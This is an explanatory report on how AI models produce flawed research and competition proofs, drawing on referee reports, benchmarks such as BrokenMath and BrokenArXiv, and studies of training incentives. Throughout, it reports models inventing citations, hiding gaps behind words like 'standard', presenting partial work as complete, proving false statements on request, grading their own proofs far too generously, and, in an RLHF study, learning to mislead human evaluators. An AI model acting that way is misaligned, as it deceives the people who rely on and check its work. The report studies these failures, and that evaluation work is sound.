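Someone who has checked ten careful steps expects the eleventh to be careful too. The word "standard" also discourages questions in the way Aberdein describes for "trivial". Honest mathematicians often use the word too, because specialists share many routine arguments. In 8C, it should have raised suspicion because it appeared at the one step where the problem was hard. Fejes Tóth had objected to the same thing in Hsiang's proof of Kepler's conjecture.

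Uneven detail doesn't prove that an argument is wrong. All four solutions to problem 7 explained standard facts at more length than necessary and left out some less standard arguments, yet the referees accepted them all. A correct solution to problem 9 justified a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". Good writing isn't much evidence that an argument is right, either. The referees complained that both accepted solutions to problem 6 were hard to read, and one said 6C's conceptual underpinnings had been "stripped out". A reader choosing by style would have preferred 8C, which was clear but wrong.

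### Theorems that nobody proved

Nobody re-proves every result that a research paper relies on, so readers usually accept a reference to a numbered proposition. In problem 4, Larry Guth of MIT asked about maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never increase the area of a surface. The task is to prove that if the first box is very thin compared with the second, its sides still satisfy at least one of two lower bounds.

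Submission 4C, also by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and immediately deduced the result. The paper exists, but it contains no such statement. The reader sees a short, valid deduction from what looks like a published theorem by the leading expert, but the entire proof is missing. The false citation hides the gap, as the word "compactness" does in the compactness trick. The invented theorem was also plausible, since Guth says that mathematicians had already solved a simpler problem of similar form in all dimensions.

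All three referees caught the false quotation. A reader who knew that Guth had posed the problem might have been suspicious even without seeing the paper, because he was unlikely to pose a research problem that followed in a few lines from a published proposition.

Submissions 3B and 3C borrowed from the literature in smaller pieces. In problem 3, some weights add up to 1, and each weight counts with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the total is $p$ on average. The task is to find the values of $p$ for which, whatever the weights, the total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$. For example, $p = 0.6$ fails because, with two weights of 1/2, a total of at least 0.6 requires both to count, which has probability only 0.36.

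Both submissions reduced the problem to two lemmas, one comparing arbitrary weights with equal weights and the other giving an estimate for equal weights. The reduction was straightforward, but both submissions credited the lemmas to published sources that do not appear to contain them. For 3B, the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the comparison lemma. For 3C, they pointed out that a slightly weaker version of the lemma would already give a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was still open. The lemma would therefore have been a notable result, but the submission presented it as already known.

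Comparison inequalities for sums of random quantities are common, so a probabilist might well think they had seen the lemma before. A reader who compared 3B with 3C would also have seen that both solutions rely on much the same pair of lemmas. That agreement is weak evidence that the lemmas are correct, because the UCLA system behind 3B runs on GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that wrote 3C.

Some false premises carry no citation. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small Google model, wrote for three of the first-batch problems. None contained a confirmed fabricated citation, but every one rested on at least one essential claim with no justification. The audit searched automatically for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "fundamental result", and a second model judged whether each phrase covered for a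 missing argument. All five claims that the second model confirmed were real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had applied a theorem or formula in a setting where it doesn't hold, without using any such phrase. Eight proofs by one model can't establish a rate, but the result suggests that a reader who looks only for such phrases will miss many unsupported steps.

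In October, First Proof's reviewers found the frontier models substantially better at citing the literature than in June, but judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other six did not necessarily contain false references, since failing to credit earlier work also counts as inadequate citation.

### Nearly true

Submission 5C misquoted a real result. Problem 5 concerned a quantity that varies along a line segment and changes under constant random noise. The task was to decide whether this process can have more than one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution that the process preserves. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro showed correctly that one exists. To show that there is only one, it claimed that, from every starting state, the process has zero probability of reaching any set of states that has probability zero under the invariant measure.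 The cited result guarantees this only for almost every starting state, so there can be exceptions if together they have probability zero under the invariant measure.

For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 jumps to a uniformly random position at each step, unless it is exactly 1/2, in which case it stays there forever. The uniform distribution is invariant and gives the point 1/2 probability zero, so from almost every starting point, the next position is uniformly random. But the distribution that puts all its probability on 1/2 is also invariant. A proof of uniqueness therefore has to deal with the states that "almost every" leaves out.

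This mistake is easy to miss because it changes only a word, and because probabilists rightly ignore events of probability zero in much of their work. The submission called the property the "key point" but supported it with the wrong citation. All three referees recommended rejection, though they said a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Another AI system, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, solved the same problem with a new argument that the referees rated essentially flawless.

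Many hidden errors are statements that are true in one setting but applied in a similar one where they fail. Martin Hairer's question in the first batch concerned the $\Phi^4_3$ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory in three dimensions. Some AI answers assumed that this measure is equivalent to a simpler distribution called the free field, which is true in two dimensions but not in three, and then reasoned correctly to a false conclusion. Weinberger refuted a lemma in another proof by sliding the infinite number line along itself, which moves every point even though the line's Lefschetz number is −1. For finite shapes, a nonzero Lefschetz number guarantees that some point stays fixed.

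Sometimes the extra assumption is much simpler. *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025), a mathematician's account of working with these systems, describes a proof that split into cases according to whether a whole number $n$ was even or odd. The even case included the words "Since n/2 is odd". That is true for 6 and 10 but not for 8 or 12, and the proof never dealt with multiples of 4. The claim is easy to overlook because it is given as a reason for something else, so the reader focuses on the conclusion.

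### The wrong question

A proof can also be correct in every line and still not prove the requested theorem. Submission 4B proved a different, weaker theorem than Guth's that follows from standard facts. It was long, proved many trivialities, and discussed at length an estimate that also appears in Guth's solution, but never used it. A reader who checks the steps one at a time may find no fault with them, because the error only shows when the reader compares the last line with the problem, which may be ten pages earlier.

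The substitution can be as small as changing the order of two phrases. Paul Nelson's first-batch question asked for a single function $W$ that works for all representations $\pi$ of a certain kind. Some AI answers constructed a different $W$ for each $\pi$, which is much easier and already well known. This is the same locks-and-keys mistake that invalidated the compactness proof. In some of these cases, but not all, the model said it had solved a weaker problem.

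Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a particular long-run distribution and ruled out processes whose steps use the formula for that distribution. The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which works for any distribution because its steps use that distribution's formula. Others replaced the polynomials in the question with a related family that has a published solution. Either answer would impress someone who had not noticed the restriction or did not know that the two families differ.

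In 10D, the substitution was in a definition. The problem was to show that certain von Neumann algebras, which are systems of infinite-dimensional matrices, have a property called proper proximality. Momus, a Princeton system running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted a proof with a definition of the property that one referee called "plainly wrong". It cited a paper written before the property was defined for algebras this general. The proof's whole strategy was therefore unrelated to the problem. Readers tend not to scrutinize a definition because it makes no claim that needs proof. A specialist who knows the term would see the error, but a reader who has never met it can only learn it from the page.

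### Published lists of errors

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to sort these errors into types in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*. They gave ten models 200 proof problems from junior high school to undergraduate level and had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the failures into ten types. Invalid deductions, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs dominated in every model. The best model proved just under 60% of the problems. That figure dates from mid-2025, but the error types are still recognisable. One example of a hidden assumption is exchanging a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence, which is similar to the compactness error.

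The proportions deserve less confidence than the types. People checked 240 of Gemini's verdicts on whether a proof was correct, but they did not check which type of error each proof contained. Gemini was also strict, and sometimes marked a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even though the proof used it correctly. One entry in the list contains a mistake. It correctly states that $a<b$ and $c<d$ do not imply $a-c<b-d$, but attributes this to cases where $c$ and $d$ are negative. Their signs are irrelevant, since $0<1$ and $2<5$, for instance, would give $-2<-4$.

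Later lists of error types are closer to research. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* derived four types from the comments of the first-batch problem setters. It distinguishes fabricated citations from "premise smuggling", asserting a substantial claim as if it were background knowledge. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) separates errors in the chain of reasoning from "hallucination" errors, such as inserting an assumption or solving a narrower problem. The table classifies the cases above, although several could reasonably go in more than one box.

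| Case | Guo and colleagues | *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* | *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum "by compactness" | Hidden assumption | Premise smuggling | Unsupported inference |
| "Standard arguments" at the crux (8C) | Vague argument | Premise smuggling | Unsupported inference |
| Theorem missing from the cited source (4C, 3B, 3C) | No specific type | Citation fabrication | Inserted assumption |
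| "Everywhere" for "almost everywhere" (5C) | Hidden assumption | Citation fabrication or premise smuggling | Overgeneralization |
| Weaker theorem (4B) | Replacing the claim with a weaker one | Silent reformulation | Narrower problem |
| Fabricated definition (10D) | No specific type | No close match | Irrelevant problem |

The 2025 list does not include false citations, probably because school and undergraduate proofs seldom cite anything. In problems closer to research, an error can be hidden in a citation as well as in the argument.

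The path-planning study also found that generic instructions to reason step by step reduced errors in the reasoning but increased hallucinated premises. A proof written under such instructions may therefore be tidier but start from a false premise. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) also has a separate group for faults in premises and problem statements, which covers altered, invented and omitted conditions. A language model made the groups from the faults it was shown, so the labels could differ on another run, but this group matches what the First Proof referees found independently.

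### Which errors get past experts

Some errors deceive only people who don't know the subject. Submission 4D, also from Momus, stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee refuted them by imagining both boxes $c$ times larger, which multiplies the left sides by $c^4$ and the right sides by $c^5$, so the inequalities can't hold at every size. A physics student who checks units would see this. The invented definition in 10D is another error of this kind. These cases may not represent Momus at its best, since its makers reported signs that technical faults had corrupted the run.

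Fabricated citations are unusual because they can deceive an expert in a hurry, while a beginner can catch them by checking whether the cited paper contains the claim. This check may take some training when the paper states the claim in different language.

The errors most likely to mislead an expert are plausible claims that nobody has proved. In 8A, the ETH Zurich and Aarhus system claimed that a formula describes a certain chain of matroids and presented this as a known result from the literature. One of its citations proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time on how one might prove it. They disagreed about whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions. An expert might accept such a claim because it fits their intuition.

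AI-written proofs can also fail to check that local constructions fit together globally. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether one can smooth out a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. The best answers correctly smoothed it near each corner and then joined the pieces. Abouzaid knew at once that the joining had a gap, because the answers didn't discuss whether the choices at different corners were compatible. Finding the specific error in one of them still took careful reading. It claimed that one can choose neighbourhoods of the edges that don't meet the neighbourhoods of the corners, which is impossible because every edge runs into a corner.

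Pixton argues that a human proof usually has only a few points where an error is likely, while in an AI proof every line is suspect, and that most people overrate their ability to check one. The referee reports are a little more encouraging. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) selected 16 second-batch solutions on which the referees agreed. Three were correct, and the referees had identified 24 errors in the other 13, an average of fewer than two each, so it makes sense to check the crux first. But this average may be too low for AI proofs in general, because the selection left out one system whose proofs each had many errors, and a referee who has found a fatal mistake has little reason to look for more.

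The reports also leave out any error that every referee missed. Finding those errors means rechecking proofs that experts had already passed. OpenAI released eleven preprints claiming progress on central problems, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, so here too the proofs were flawed but the results held up.

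## Why language models write proofs they cannot complete

A mathematician who gets stuck can write up the part that works and say where it stops. Models sometimes do this too. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in First Proof's second batch, the Momus system conceded that its solution to problem 2 was partial. But the submissions that invented a theorem or appealed to "standard arguments" at the key step looked like finished proofs. One possible reason models write such proofs is that most tests give no more credit for stopping than for being wrong.

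### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a blank, and takes away $c$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average. This is better than a blank when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$, an answer is worth giving if it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a 2026 study of systems that look up documents before answering, sets $c=4$, so an answer has to be at least 80% likely to be right. With $c=0$, the threshold is zero, so any guess is better than a blank.

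Most tests of language models set $c=0$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including both mathematical ones. Suppose two models can each solve 60 problems out of 100. One leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The guesser wins by 64 to 60, despite its 36 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would lose by 28 to 60.

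Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to deduct points for errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. They pair a 75% confidence threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. First Proof adopted negative marks for its third batch. The calculation shows how a test-taker would maximize its score, but it doesn't show that marking schemes made today's models bluff. Testing that would require training the same model under both kinds of marking.

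Penalties for wrong proofs discourage bluffing only to the extent that graders catch the errors. If a grader accepts a wrong proof with probability $q$, a submission earns the point with probability $p+(1-p)q$, and this is the number to compare with the threshold. If $c=1$ and the grader accepts 40% of wrong proofs, a proof with only a 20% chance of being right has a 52% chance of acceptance, so it is worth submitting.

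The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives partial credit and does not penalise wrong proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that officially took part in the 2026 contest. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments by its model graders were favourable. If no proof passed, it submitted the highest-ranked one. Its verifiers scored its best attempts at problems 3 and 6 at only about 4 points out of 14 combined, but it submitted them anyway. Each earned one point, bringing the total to 30. Gold required 29, so the system would have missed it if it had left both problems blank.

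### What training rewards

Some errors can be explained without incentives. A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage should produce errors even if the text contains none. Writing only valid statements is in a sense harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will write some invalid ones. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The link between a proposition in a paper and the theorem it proves is a somewhat similar fact. This may be why ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited an invented theorem to one of Guth's propositions, but that is a guess.

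Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a rule scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the rule can detect.

Training in mathematics has usually rewarded models for a correct final answer. This rule would give full marks to a student who crosses out both sixes in 16/64 and gets the correct answer, 1/4. It also can't score a problem that asks for a proof, and it gives an admission of failure the same zero as a wrong answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still frequently write invalid proofs and often approve proofs with obvious flaws. We would expect this if training never rewarded valid steps, but there could be other causes.

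A model grader can score a whole proof, so it can reward the reasoning as well as the final answer. But if it accepts a wrong proof, that proof gets the same reward as a correct one, and the writer has no incentive to admit a gap that the grader would miss.

### A disputed experiment on human approval

Training on human approval has the same weakness, because people can rate a wrong answer that looks right as highly as a correct one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of answers, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

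Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of this kind of task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because participants tended to check programs with a few simple tests. To judge the results, 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

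People approved the models' work more often after training, but it was hardly more often correct. The false acceptance rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
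| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

In the ICLR Blogposts post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in that paper's code. It cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original story experiment with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98%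 of the time. They then supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that could process them, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

They conclude that the missing text caused the entire original effect in that setting, but their own control experiment doesn't support this. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, and they had defined the problem as that fall. The effect may therefore have depended on the older model too. They also didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows models misleading people as a result of ordinary training.

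Neither study involved proofs, so it is still conjecture that human approval teaches models to write persuasive wrong ones. There is clearer evidence that experts can approve a wrong proof. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at First Proof's first batch of problems by a model it was training for rigour, so that it could think for hours and remain "highly confident in its conclusions". *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians. If the company's first opinion had been used as the reward, training would have reinforced a wrong proof.

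### Requests to prove something false

Sometimes a model cannot complete a proof because the statement is false. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, collected problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model turn them into false but plausible statements. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has at least one non-real root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. An IMO medallist checked and refined the statements, leaving 504. When ten models were asked to prove them, GPT-5 did best but still produced a supposed proof in 29.0% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2%.

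Language models write these proofs partly because they lack the ability to write correct ones. On problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions when it had failed to prove the true version, but only 21.5% when it had succeeded. A small model judged whether GPT-5 had proved the true version. The 21.5% is harder to explain, because in those cases GPT-5 could prove a statement that contradicts the one it accepted.

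Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning uncritical acceptance of what a user says, but deference to the user can't fully explain it. Models were more likely to "prove" a false statement when the researchers edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have proposed the statement itself. Models may also learn not to question a statement that follows "prove that", because in textbooks and competitions it is nearly always true. If that were the full explanation, training on false statements should help a lot. But when the researchers trained a small model on a set in which 90% of the examples concerned false statements, its rate of "proving" such statements fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. A prompt to check the statement first helped DeepSeek-V3.1 much more, improving its rate by 34.1 points, mostly because it proved the corrected statement without mentioning the error.

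*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about the MathArena testing platform, describes a similar test of newer models using research mathematics. Its BrokenArXiv benchmark consists of 87 false statements, made by altering statements from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove the statement. The table compares some of the results with scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the statements to prove are true.

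| Model | Olympiad score | BrokenArXiv score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The better provers were also better at resisting false statements, but proving ability alone doesn't explain the gap between the top two models. GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the olympiad but 34 points higher on BrokenArXiv. The tendency to "prove" false statements can evidently change a lot from one model to the next, and more recent models may do better still.

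Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, attribute the tendency to training that rewards giving an answer but not declining to give one. They test a remedy but not this explanation. They trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and rewarded it for correct verdicts. On 400 new statements, it called 79.0% of the false ones false, up from 38.0%, but it also called 51.5% of the true ones false, up from 38.5%. The model learned to tell true statements from false ones, but it also became more likely to call any statement false, and someone who used it to filter theorems would lose about half of the correct ones. Its score on BrokenArXiv's sycophancy test rose only from 14.55% to 19.47%, which could be due to chance, so training a model to judge statements may not stop it from trying to prove false ones when asked.

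### An instruction not to stop

First Proof gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all ten problems in its second batch, using a prompt supplied by an OpenAI researcher. The prompt asked for a complete and rigorous proof, with proofs or "careful citations" for every intermediate statement. It also told the model to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". It gave no instructions for reporting a partial result, so a model that followed the prompt literally had no acceptable way to answer if it got stuck.

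The prompt may have led the model to invent a theorem and attribute it to Guth, since a citation was one of the two permitted ways to support a step. First Proof's results can't show whether it did, because First Proof reported one answer per problem and tried no other wording. The model's answers to problems 1, 2, 6 and 7 also passed the referees under the same prompt. Comparing ChatGPT with Momus doesn't answer the question either, because Momus runs on a different model. Momus's own record is also mixed, since it admitted that its solution to problem 2 was partial but submitted an argument for the wrong answer to problem 1. Testing the instruction's effect would require running the same model many times on the same problems, with and without it. The BrokenMath experiment shows that wording can matter, since asking models to check a statement first made them less likely to "prove" a false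 one.

### Training models to judge their own proofs

Developers can also reward a model for admitting that its proof is wrong. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to score proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. They then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. But when they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

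They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. A response in the right format earns

$$0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{accuracy of self-score}) \times (\text{quality of analysis}).$$

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's. The quality is high if the faults the generator lists are real and justify its score. The generator earns 0 if it calls a fatally flawed proof perfect, and 0.24 if it calls the same proof worthless and gives a sound explanation. It earns 1 for a correct proof with a correct self-assessment.

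This reproduces the attempt-or-abstain calculation. Suppose that a proof is either fully correct, with probability $p$, or worthless, and that the generator's analysis is sound whenever its verdict is right. The self-assessment then scores $0.24p$ on average if it calls the proof correct and $0.24(1-p)$ if it calls it worthless. Calling the proof correct therefore gives the higher average score only if $p$ is more than one half, the same threshold as with a penalty of 1. Calling the proof worthless doesn't lower the score for the proof itself, which doesn't depend on the verdict. The generator still has an incentive to write the proof, since a failed attempt loses no points.

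The verifier also had a loophole, because it could give a flawed proof the right low score while listing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the faults were real. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed.

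Moshkov and colleagues made two specialist versions of their Nemotron model. They trained one on 414,890 worked examples, of which 57% showed how to verify a proof and only 14% how to write one from scratch. The rest showed how to repair proofs and check verifiers' judgments. They trained the other with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on DeepSeek's but setting the weight on self-assessment to zero, so the model got no reward for honestly admitting failure.

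The IMO system combined both specialists with the original model and relied on its panel of verifiers to catch errors. Its gold medal shows that a system can write excellent proofs even if not every part of it is trained to be candid, as long as something else checks them. But both the verifiers and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards put the system's total at about 32 points, because they scored its attempts at problems 3 and 6 too high.

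## Grading competition proofs with a marking scheme

The IMO's official graders gave the Nemotron system fewer points than its own verifiers had. These graders follow a procedure that the olympiad developed for students' handwritten solutions. Researchers who test language models on proofs have copied much of this procedure because it gives graders a common way to score unfinished proofs.

### How a solution gets its score

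An IMO contestant attempts six problems over two days. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each solution earns a whole number of points up to 7, so a perfect score is 42. The graders, called coordinators, work from a marking scheme for each problem. A jury of national team leaders approves the schemes before the contest, so nobody can tailor one to a particular student's solution.

The coordinators start by solving the problem themselves. Evan Chen, a coordinator who writes as vEnhance, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that one of the hardest parts of drafting a scheme is that nobody has seen any students' work yet. The problem he coordinated in 2024 asked how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid of hidden monsters. The coordinators proved that every optimal strategy fits one narrow pattern, so they knew roughly what any correct solution would look like. Even so, the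 first draft took them most of a day. Most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7.

After the exam, each country's leader and deputy read their own team's solutions, while the coordinators read them separately. Two coordinators then meet the country's representatives to agree on a score. The leaders make the best honest case for their students, and the coordinators try to treat all countries alike. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury. In 2024, no dispute came close to reaching the jury. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) has a similar system. Under its *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, seven leaders settle any remaining disputes, and they must follow the approved scheme unless the chair of the jury and the chief coordinator both allow a change.

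A complete proof by an unexpected route is easy to score once the graders have checked it, because it deserves 7 points. Incomplete or slightly wrong solutions are harder to score when the scheme didn't foresee them. In 2025, Chen's team spent a long time arguing about a deduction that Chen thinks no student made. The team had not planned for students who proved a key fact only under an extra assumption, or whose example was wrong at a single value.

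### The 2025 USA olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of grading to language models. In March 2025, they began testing models on all six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. The current version of the study covers eleven models, each of which attempted every problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions. Four judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their national selections, graded three problems each, so two judges read every solution. The two could give different scores, and the published scores are averages. The judges didn't know which model had written a solution, except for five models added later.

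The USAMO publishes no official marking schemes, so the judges checked solutions from an online forum and used them to write their own schemes. They also gave points where appropriate to approaches that a scheme didn't cover.

Their scheme for problem 1 shows how the points work. The problem is to prove that, for any positive whole numbers $k$ and $d$, every digit of $n^k$ in base $2n$ is greater than $d$ when $n$ is odd and large enough. With $n=7$ and $k=2$, for example, $49=3\times 14+7$, so the digits are 3 and 7. In the table, $\lfloor x\rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down.

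| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Give a formula for each digit: the one in position $i$, counting from 0 on the right, is the remainder of $\lfloor n^k/(2n)^i\rfloor$ on division by $2n$ | 1 |
| Rewrite the formula so that the remainder comes before the rounding | 3 |
| Deduce that the digit is at least $\lfloor n/2^i\rfloor$ | 2 |
| Show that there are at most $k$ digits, and choose how large $n$ has to be | 1 |

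The second step is the key step. Let $r$ be the remainder from dividing $n^k$ by $(2n)^{i+1}$. The digit equals $\lfloor r/(2n)^i\rfloor$. For $i<k$, both $n^k$ and $(2n)^{i+1}$ are multiples of $n^{i+1}$, so $r$ is too. Also, $r$ is odd, because $n^k$ is odd and $(2n)^{i+1}$ is even, so $r$ can't be 0. Therefore $r$ is at least $n^{i+1}$, which gives the bound in the third row. Since $n^k<(2n)^k$, there are at most $k$ digits, and all of them exceed $d$ once $n$ is at least $2^{k-1}(d+1)$.

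A solver who writes down the formula and calls the rest trivial gets 1 point, while one who does everything except count the digits gets 6. The count matters because the bound $n/2^i$ gets weaker with every further digit, and the proof depends on where the digits stop.

The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored between 0.9 and 2.0. Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the easiest two, so 30% is equivalent to solving only about two problems. Three of the top four models came out after the problems were public. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best model released before the contest at just below 5%. That figure must exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Petrov and colleagues count it as available in time.

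The judges classified the first fault in each failed solution as faulty logic, an unproven assumption, a lack of creativity (meaning a fundamentally wrong strategy), or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, proved a claim for one index and then used it for all of them. o3-mini often called essential steps trivial. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges couldn't find. Most models calculated well, and all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem used brute-force algebra.

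Some faults looked like habits from training on final answers. Problem 5 asks for every $k$ that makes an expression a whole number for all $n$. QwQ, a model from the Chinese developer Qwen, correctly found that every even $k$ works but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. Many models also checked a few small cases and assumed the pattern continued, which often works when only the answer counts.

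Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always claimed that they had, with two attempts by o3 at problem 2 the only notable exceptions. Petrov and colleagues also asked three of the models to grade all the solutions, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample grading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its own proofs 18.4 points out of 42, compared with 1.5 from the human judges, and o3-mini gave itself 19.5, compared with 0.9. Both were about as generous to the other models, so they were probably bad at recognising wrong proofs in general. o4-mini was stricter but still gave itself 15.9, about twice the judges' 8.0.

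### Right answers without right proofs

These scores were surprising because some of the same models did very well on final-answer benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored near the top of the scale on the AIME, a USAMO qualifier whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the USAMO, they scored 25% and 19%. But USAMO problems are much harder, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from having to write a proof. Finding out requires grading the reasoning behind correct answers to the same questions.

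For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect over four weeks. The proofs covered 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs.

The judges had to accept a proof if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. An accepted proof could contain a small, easily fixed calculation error, miss an easily settled edge case, or skip a step that follows without much work. The judges had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, extended a pattern without proof, or cited a result that a quick search couldn't find. The prompt had told the models not to skip steps. If a model called a step trivial anyway, the judges had to assume that it couldn't prove the step.

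This last rule would deal with the appeal to "standard arguments" in 8C and the word "compactness" in the false proof about $f$. A judge reading a written proof can't ask for clarification, so any doubt counts against the proof. The rule will wrongly reject some proofs whose gaps the model could have filled.

To compare proof grades with final-answer scores, Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems from four 2025 contests and graded the proofs in solutions whose final answers were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Some of the rejected proofs may have been too brief, since omitting heavy algebra is enough to fail. Even so, models with similar final-answer scores can differ a lot in how often their reasoning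 is sound.

The errors could be tiny. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 correctly showed that a quantity $X$ is at least $3-S/3$ and that $S$ is at least 3, then concluded that $X$ is at least 2. But the first bound gets weaker as $S$ grows, and at $S=6$ it guarantees only that $X$ is at least 1. A reader who skims the line may see $3-1=2$ and miss the error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often for questions unrelated to geometry, such as one about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. The citations always appeared where the model seemed to be stuck.

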